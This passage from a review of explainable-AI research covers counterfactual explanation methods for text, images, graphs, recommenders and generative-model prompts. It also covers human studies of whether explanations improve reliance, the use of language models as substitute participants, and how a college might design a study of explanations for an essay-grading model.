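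Newer models surely write better than GPT-4 Turbo, but they would still lack information about what BERT responds to. A simpler remedy would be to generate many edits, run each through the classifier and keep only those that work. McAleese and Keane recommend combining language models with gradient-based methods, which has the same aim.

Even CLOSS makes the wrong kind of change for the failed essay, because it swaps individual words. The student needs an explanation such as "you would have passed if you had answered the objection in your third paragraph", and testing that means adding sentences that fit the rest of the argument. A prompted language model could write them, but the college would then have to check that the classifier passes the new essay and that the model hadn't also improved the grammar.

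Low perplexity is also a questionable standard for text other than ordinary prose. A radiology report full of abbreviations may have high perplexity under GPT-2 even if a radiologist would find it normal.

### Graphs and recommendations

A graph consists of points and the links between them, such as atoms and bonds, or people and friendships. A person can name a link, and counting the links added or removed gives a simple distance between the original graph and the changed one. It is harder to judge whether the changed graph is plausible, because two graphs may need different rules even though a computer stores them in the same form. For example, a rule against carbon atoms with five ordinary bonds would be wrong if applied to people with five friends. Zeid and Bender note that researchers have built separate counterfactual methods for graphs and for proteins.

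*Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for tabular data to systems that rank films, books or shops for a user. The adapted method changes the user's past interactions, such as watching a film. It can only remove or reduce these interactions, so that explanations take the form "we recommended this because you watched that". Adding interactions would produce puzzling explanations such as "we recommended this because you haven't watched that".

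For a recommended item, the alternative outcome is dropping out of the top *k*. Suppose a site shows its top two films, and that A scores 1.80, B 1.75 and C 1.70. Under a natural rule, a counterfactual succeeds if it lowers A's score to B's old score of 1.75 or less. But removing a film from the user's history can lower every score at once, for example to 1.65, 1.60 and 1.50, and A would still come first. When Černý and colleagues used a rule like this, about 30% of the counterfactuals left the item in the top *k*. They had to require that *k* or more other items score at least as high as A.

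To judge plausibility, they trained a probability model on users' histories. There were too many items to model individually, so they grouped Netflix films by year of release and the items in most other datasets by the categories supplied. A different grouping would lead to different explanations. When films are grouped by year, for example, someone who follows one director across four decades would look unusual, while someone who watches anything new would not.

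Rewarding plausibility also had a drawback, because it raised the average number of removed interactions from 1.7 to 2.7 on data from the review site Yelp. When Černý and colleagues instead required counterfactuals to be at least as plausible as the median user, the search often had no solution.

### Changing concepts instead of pixels or words

With all these methods, people have to rebuild the parts by hand for each new kind of data, but that could be temporary. If language can describe a shadow, an argument and a debt, a method that changes descriptions might work on all three.

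Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, try this with classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private. One model describes the photograph in words, and a language model reduces the description to tags, such as "woman" and "wedding dress". The next step uses an embedding space, in which both pictures and phrases are lists of numbers and similar meanings have similar lists. To remove a concept *c* from a photograph with the list *x*, the method computes

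*x̂* = *x* − *e*_*c*

where *e*_*c* is the list for a phrase naming the concept minus the list for a neutral phrase such as "a photo of object", scaled to length 1. It tries every combination of up to three tags and keeps some that change the classifier's output. For a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency". No one has to generate a picture or train the explainer.

The new method found an explanation for 99% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. Baia and Cavallaro compared it with CounTEX, an earlier method whose fixed list of concepts they had to extend by hand. CounTEX could change the output for every photograph, but often only by altering more than 50 concepts. A separate tagging program could find only 35% of CounTEX's three main concepts in the photographs in the first dataset and 15% in the second, compared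 with at least 75% of the new method's tags. A general list of concepts therefore worked badly, and the improvement came from making a new list for each image.

Some of the successes may have little to do with the concept removed. When Baia and Cavallaro added random noise to each photograph's numbers up to 200 times, the output also changed for many photographs. These changes usually had low confidence, so they filter out low-confidence changes. But random noise also produced changes with a confidence of at least 0.7 for 3% of photographs in one dataset and 26% in the other.

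The naming, the arithmetic and the choice among explanations could move to chest X-rays unchanged. But the classifier has to take the embedding as its input, so the method can't explain a model that a hospital already uses on pixels. It also can't test a concept that is missing from the tags. For one photograph of six people around a table, the tags left out the people, although the description mentioned them. A model trained mostly on everyday photographs might well describe an X-ray without mentioning a faint shadow.

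Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, apply a similar idea to text. A language model rewrites a text so that one concept changes, such as the ambiance described in a restaurant review, while certain others stay the same. The effect on a classifier *f* is then

*f*(rewritten text) − *f*(original text)

This measures how much a concept matters and doesn't require the decision to change, so it is looser than a counterfactual explanation. The rewritten texts don't depend on the classifier, so a college could write one set and use it to compare several grading models. Gat and colleagues tested the method on five models, including large ones that had received no training for the task. They also prove that such rewrites always rank concepts in the right order of effect if they match, on average, what a real change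 in the concept would have produced. Methods that look only at correlations don't have this guarantee.

Choosing what to hold fixed requires local knowledge, and Gat and colleagues need a diagram of which concepts cause which to make that choice. Suppose the college wants to know how much its model rewards answering an objection. Answering one makes an essay longer, and the model may also reward length. With invented figures, the score might rise from 0.45 to 0.60 if the rewritten essay can be longer, but only to 0.50 if its length has to stay the same. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and only someone who knows why the college is asking can choose between them.

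### Images and text together

The radiologist usually has a written report or notes as well as the X-ray. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for counterfactuals in both at once. One generative model proposes edits to the image, and another proposes replacement sentences for the report, drawn from reports in the training data. The search keeps the edits that lower the classifier's score for its original prediction. It needs only the classifier's scores, not access to its internal workings.

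The method then measures how much each source contributed by mixing the original and edited versions. Suppose the score for "abnormal" is 2.0 with the original image and report, 1.5 with the original image and the edited report, −0.8 with the edited image and the original report, and −1.0 with both edited. Restoring only the image adds 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5, and restoring only the report adds −0.8 − (−1.0) = 0.2. Restoring both adds 3.0, so the remaining 0.3 comes from the two together. In this invented example, the classifier relied mostly on the image.

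The edits changed the prediction 98.5% of the time on radiology images with reports. Hasić and colleagues also planted a hospital marker in 6% of the cases as a sign of abnormality, and the classifier learned to rely on it. In one example, removing the marker changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", while editing only the report had no effect.

The method needs no prior information about the marker to find such cases. It flags predictions with an unusual balance between image and text. It flagged every image case that followed the marker and none of the ordinary ones, but there were at most ten of each. A marker that appeared on most X-rays would not look unusual, so the method could miss the most widespread faults.

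Parts of the method are more general than anything the bank had. Hasić and colleagues applied it to a commercial model over the internet, using 47 dermatology cases with five possible answers each. The longer the written description, the more the model tended to rely on it. The method still needs generators suited to the images and reports, a set of typical cases for comparison, and a fixed list of answers. Hasić and colleagues also warn that a changed prediction doesn't guarantee that the edit makes clinical sense. A radiologist has to judge that, and each search takes 45 to 71 seconds, so the researchers see the method as a tool for later audits.

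### Prompts to generative systems

There was no alternative output to aim for with the page of comments on the essay. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) address this by adding a classifier that checks the generated text for a property such as toxicity. They then look for parts of the prompt that, if removed, would make the property absent or rare.

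Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the method runs every prompt repeatedly. In one example, GPT-2 was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Without "horrible", the average sentiment became positive, though many stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average. Someone who wanted almost no very negative stories would need a different explanation, and there might not be one.

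The general procedure replaces one piece of the prompt at a time with underscores, then tries combinations. A set of pieces counts as an explanation if hiding them brings the score below a chosen threshold and hiding only some of them doesn't. This works for any language model, but the people using it have to make several choices:

| Property of the output | Piece of the prompt | Runs | Threshold |
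|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news article | Word | 10 | Half of the articles |
| Toxic text | Word | 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Negative story | Sentence | 10 | Average sentiment of 0 |

Ten runs are so few that chance alone can produce a false explanation. If a model writes right-leaning articles 60% of the time and hiding a certain word makes no difference, there is still about a 17% chance that fewer than half of ten articles will be right-leaning. The method would then wrongly identify the word as an explanation. For a headline of ten such words, at least one false explanation is more likely than not.

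Chance can't explain every odd result, though. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, the small model OLMo wrote right-leaning articles in eight of ten runs. Hiding "Trump" reduced this to none, but hiding "to" reduced it to one. Perhaps a headline with a blank no longer reads as a headline, so it hardly matters which word is hidden. The method does little to keep the altered headlines plausible.

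The explanations were informative when Goethals and colleagues pooled them. They took the 20 words that were most common in explanations relative to their frequency in headlines, and looked for these words in headlines they hadn't analysed. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles for 50% of the headlines richest in those words, compared with 38% of randomly chosen ones. When the words were replaced with synonyms, the 50% fell to 31%. Pooling helps a developer who can study many prompts, but it doesn't show that the explanation for any single article is right.

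A bank could use the method on the page that a language model writes about whether an applicant can afford a loan. The bank would need a classifier that recognises whether a page advises refusal, and it would have to decide whether to hide single figures or whole documents. The classifier supplies the definite alternative, but if it mistook cautious wording for a refusal, the method would explain what made the page cautious.

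### Language models that explain anything

Anyone can now ask a language model to explain a loan, an X-ray or an essay in words. Earlier models learned from explanations that people had written, as in the e-SNLI dataset, and most tasks had no such dataset. In 2022, Yordanov and colleagues tested whether a model could apply what it had learned from e-SNLI to two other tasks: working out what a pronoun refers to and recognising statements that go against common sense. The e-SNLI explanations helped, but the researchers also gave the models a few explanations written for the new task.

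General language models can now write a relevant and readable explanation for a new task without such examples. But the tests of self-explanations found that whether the explanation accurately describes the model still varies from task to task.

Testing such an explanation also requires the five parts. Suppose a language model gives the student's essay a failing mark, with the explanation that the essay ignored an obvious objection. To check this, the college needs a version of the essay that answers the objection and is otherwise the same. Someone has to decide what "otherwise the same" means for an essay, write a version that a student could plausibly have written, and choose how much the mark has to rise before the explanation counts as true. A second language model could do much of the writing, but a teacher would still have to check that the new essay answers the objection.

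## Applying findings about people to a different task

A college that has adapted an explanation method to essays still has to find out whether its teachers can use the explanations. Most of the experiments described so far used only one or two tasks, such as loans, alcohol limits or trivia, so their results may not hold when the task, the reader or the stakes change.

### The same experiment on another subject

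Psychologists have run a version of the alcohol experiment alongside a copy in which a fictional app predicted whether a chemical was safe to handle. The researchers kept the numbers and the underlying rule and changed only the labels. For example, units of alcohol became pH.

The 177 participants read 16 cases with either counterfactual or causal explanations, then predicted the app's output for 16 new cases. They were right 66% of the time with the alcohol app and 56% with the chemical app, where unfamiliar labels lowered their accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With both apps, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy.

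In a second experiment, 173 people read the same explanations but then said whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app significantly more often than people who had read causal explanations. They agreed about 15 percentage points more often in the safe cases, but about 8 points less often in the unsafe cases. The researchers suggest that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome. But the same pattern would also appear if counterfactuals had simply made people more willing to drive or handle the chemical, which would be an undesirable effect in a safety app.

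Two further experiments reversed all the apps' outputs and explanations, so that the alcohol app was always wrong. People's later answers matched the reversed outputs 42% to 43% of the time for alcohol and 52% to 53% for chemicals. People could fall back on what they already knew about alcohol, but they had nothing to compare the app's claims about chemicals with.

People also know more about some real tasks than others. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four kinds of explanation on two prediction tasks. Participants felt they knew something about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, but not about what kind of forest covered a piece of land. The study looked for three benefits: understanding the model, noticing when it was uncertain, and trusting it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations provided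 none of these. Counterfactuals didn't provide the third benefit even on the reoffending task. Feeling knowledgeable about reoffending may not have helped participants much, since people in Ibrahim and colleagues' recidivism study hardly did better than making the same guess every time.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) used the same design for predicting recidivism, with two datasets about defendants, and for guessing someone's occupation from a short biography. AI assistance improved people's accuracy on the biographies, but no type of explanation changed their accuracy on recidivism. However, people found the AI's help more useful with interactive explanations than with static ones on the recidivism tasks, but not on the biographies. A designer who relied on these opinions would have chosen interactive explanations for recidivism,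 where they did not measurably improve accuracy.

Findings may not generalise even within a single task. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people decided which mushrooms were safe to pick. Showing them similar examples improved their decisions most on average, but the effects varied from one mushroom to the next. Explanations seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one.

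### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two tasks that include all the information needed to answer them. In RAVEN puzzles, people choose the panel that completes a pattern of shapes. In the task from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, they read a short argument and answer a question about its logic.

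In the first study, 27 students answered each RAVEN puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Seeing the answer barely changed their confidence, but adding the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving their accuracy.

People who have just answered twice may not want to change their minds again, so this design could hide a benefit. The second study avoided that by giving 100 students different kinds of help. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Results did not differ significantly between students who saw the AI's answer alone and those who saw it with text, a heatmap or the probability of each option.

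The third study gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly. This time the explanations made a large difference:

| Shown with the question | Followed right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
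| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This result is much better than those for natural-language explanations in the earlier experiments. Students followed more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. On RAVEN, students with text explanations followed 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones.

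The LSAT result still needs replication because each group had only 20 students. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The contrast with RAVEN doesn't show that the task caused the difference, because the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed together, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the RAVEN explanations, and it had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes had to supply the counts.

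They suggest that the format may matter, because a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture, while a sentence about an argument can point straight to the relevant words. Researchers could test this by giving people the same logical problems as pictures and as text, with explanations from one model.

### Possible causes

The evidence is most direct for prior knowledge, because the chemical experiment changed only the labels. Prior knowledge can help people notice a wrong output, but it can also leave an explanation with less to add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses one study on detecting deceptive text and another on judging the sentiment of text. In the deception study, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what participants could do without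 them.

The accuracy gap between person and model sets a ceiling on the benefit. If a person is right in a share *h* of cases, the model is right in a share *a*, and their mistakes are independent, then at least one of them is right in a share

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time, her model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them is right in 94% of cases, so an explanation that always showed her which to trust would raise her accuracy to a ceiling of 94%, 14 points above the model's. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ceiling rises to 98.5%, but the possible gain over the model shrinks to 3.5 points. An experiment with a weak model can therefore show a larger benefit than is possible with a strong one, even with the same officers and loans. For the 100 students with RAVEN puzzles, the formula gives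 a ceiling of about 70%, so they had some room to improve. In practice, people and models probably share some mistakes, which would lower these ceilings, though people could exceed them if an explanation led them to a new answer.

The effort of checking would explain why natural-language explanations helped on the LSAT, but the best evidence that this effort matters is still the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who varied it directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on relying on AI, lists task difficulty among the factors that made reliance worse. People without expertise rely on the AI more as the task gets harder, which is also when they are least able to check it.

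The evidence on stakes is weaker, and the maze studies and Chan's lending experiment support opposite conclusions. In the driving experiment, the danger was imaginary, and the researchers excluded 49 people who strongly opposed ever driving after a drink or handling unsafe chemicals. This was reasonable, since such people might give the same answer to every case, but it removed the participants who took the stakes most seriously.

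### Why averages over many studies say little

Averages can hide these differences. One meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with an AI and explanations than without help, but no better than with the AI's output alone. It also found that AI assistance worked better on text than on tables. This loosely fits the LSAT result, but an average across the two tasks in Cohen and colleagues' work would hide both the 24-point gain on one and the lack of a significant gain on the other.

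The studies also differ in ways that have little to do with explanations. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of them, about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI. The remedies tested included explanations, second opinions and making people think first. They counted positive effects on reliance in 7 studies, negative effects in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. Because this tally combines different remedies and comes mostly from lay people and crowd workers, a hospital couldn't use it to predict what its radiologists would do.

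Researchers also measure reliance in different ways. Thirteen of the studies measured overreliance. Nine used relative self-reliance, which counts only the cases where the person was right before seeing wrong advice, and measures how often she keeps her answer. The two can disagree about the same behaviour. In this invented example, a loan officer sees 20 wrong recommendations on each of two kinds of loan and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with:

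| | Familiar loans | Unfamiliar loans |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kept the right answer | 12 | 6 |
| Relative self-reliance | 12/16 = 75% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Overreliance | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |

She resists bad advice equally well on familiar and unfamiliar loans. Her overreliance is higher on the unfamiliar ones because she makes more of the same mistakes as the AI even when working alone. A researcher who reported only overreliance might attribute the difference to the explanation rather than to her knowledge of the loans.

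Results can even change within one domain. Researchers repeated a study of professional fraud analysts after removing simplifications that didn't match the analysts' real work. The first study had found that a model's predictions and explanations affected the analysts' accuracy, but the repeat found no accuracy benefit.

People's opinions of the help don't reliably show whether it improves their decisions, either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, and people also found the AI more helpful. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers to reviewers. Explanations made people more confident, and most of those who saw highlighted text found it helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions.

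### Language models in place of participants

If findings don't transfer, every new domain needs its own experiment, and experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested whether language models could replace human participants by giving 14 models adapted versions of five published studies.

They didn't expect the models to match people's scores, only to put the explanations in the same order. Let μᵢ be people's average score with explanation *i*, and εᵢ the error in the model's estimate of it. The model is sure to rank two explanations correctly if

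|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In the first alcohol experiment, people scored 2.2 points higher with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. A model could score about 20 points too high with both and still rank them correctly, as long as its two errors differed by less than 2.2 points. If the real difference between two explanations is smaller, the model's errors can differ by less before it risks ranking them wrongly.

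A correlation of 1 in the table means the same order as people's, and −1 means the reverse:

| What the models had to reproduce | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three explanation types taught people most | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Which of three kinds of support led to the best income predictions | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Which of six explanations made people want to see a film | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
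| Which of three dashboards helped health professionals improve a model | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Whether people are less willing to make larger changes to get a loan | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. With only three conditions, a random order gives a positive correlation half the time. The first row also uses the order from the alcohol experiment as the correct answer, although the causal group there didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so a model that "fails" this test could be right about people. To keep the models from relying on prior information about alcohol, Kenny and colleagues also replaced it with meaningless variables, which was sensible but made a familiar task unfamiliar.

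The failures suggest that a stand-in has to pass a new test for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the human order perfectly for teaching and income predictions, but both scored −0.5 on the dashboards. Only five of the 14 models scored clearly above zero on that task.

The reliance study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), also used a second task, on biographies. Kenny and colleagues moved it to an appendix because the models did so well without help that explanations could hardly add anything. The results for people also differed between the tasks. AI advice with highlighted features ranked below no AI help for income but above it for biographies. A language model that reproduced the income ranking would have misled anyone who applied that ranking to biographies.

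Models can also be trained to predict people's ratings. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues trained models on people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. On counterfactuals it hadn't seen, the best model classified ratings as low, medium or high with 81% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But its accuracy was only 50% for ratings of whether the suggested change would work, and training hadn't improved that. This may be the rating that matters most to someone who has been refused a loan.

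Language models may also be poor stand-ins for reviewers because they process all the text in their prompts, whereas Spillner and colleagues found that people often barely read explanations. Studies that use models may therefore miss the most common way explanations fail. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement studies with people. A college could use models to narrow ten draft formats to two, provided the formats differ substantially, and then test those two on teachers.

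### The smallest study worth running

Suppose the college wants to know whether explanations help teachers catch wrong marks from its grading model. It should start without the AI, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* advises. About ten teachers could decide whether each of 40 essays should pass. The college would choose essays that a panel has already marked carefully, including ten that the model marked wrongly.

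If the teachers judge nearly all of those ten correctly, they know enough to catch the model's errors, and the main risk is that its marks will sway them. If they get nearly all of them wrong, reasons alone probably won't help, and the college should look for an explanation that adds evidence, such as a pointer to the paragraph that answers the objection.

For the main study, the college assigns other teachers at random to see either the model's mark alone or the mark with an explanation. If the only comparison group had no AI, the college would count the benefit of the mark as a benefit of the explanation. The teachers should be the people who will do the job, working under their usual time limits. In many experiments, people decide before they see the AI's answer, which gives more detailed measures but can change how they rely on it. The college should use that order only if teachers will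 work that way in practice.

| Measure | Why the college needs it |
|---|---|
| Share of right marks accepted | Shows whether the explanation causes needless doubt |
| Share of wrong marks accepted | Shows whether it helps teachers catch errors |
| Correct decisions overall | Allows a comparison with accepting every mark |
| Confidence in each decision | Shows whether teachers become surer without being right more often |
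| Time per essay | Shows whether the college can afford the checking |

The number of teachers needed depends mainly on the wrong marks, because there are fewer of them than correct marks. Suppose teachers accept half of the wrong marks, and the college wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. If all the judgements were independent, each group would need about 167 judgements of wrong marks. But judgements by the same teacher tend to be similar. With ten wrong marks per teacher and a correlation of 0.1 between the same teacher's judgements, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 317, or 32 teachers in each group. A smaller study could still detect an effect as large as the one on the LSAT, but it would probably miss a fall from 50% to 35%.

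A quarter of the model's marks are wrong in this study, probably more than in normal use. To estimate accuracy in normal use, the college can put the two acceptance rates and the model's real error rate into the earlier accuracy formula. The estimate will still be rough, since teachers who see many errors may become more suspicious than usual.

The college should test explanations separately with students who contest their marks. As with the court decisions, some marks should contain an error the students could discover, so that the college can count challenges to wrong and right marks separately, with and without an explanation. If the explanation is also supposed to help students pass next time, the college should ask them to revise the essay and have both a teacher and the model mark the revision.
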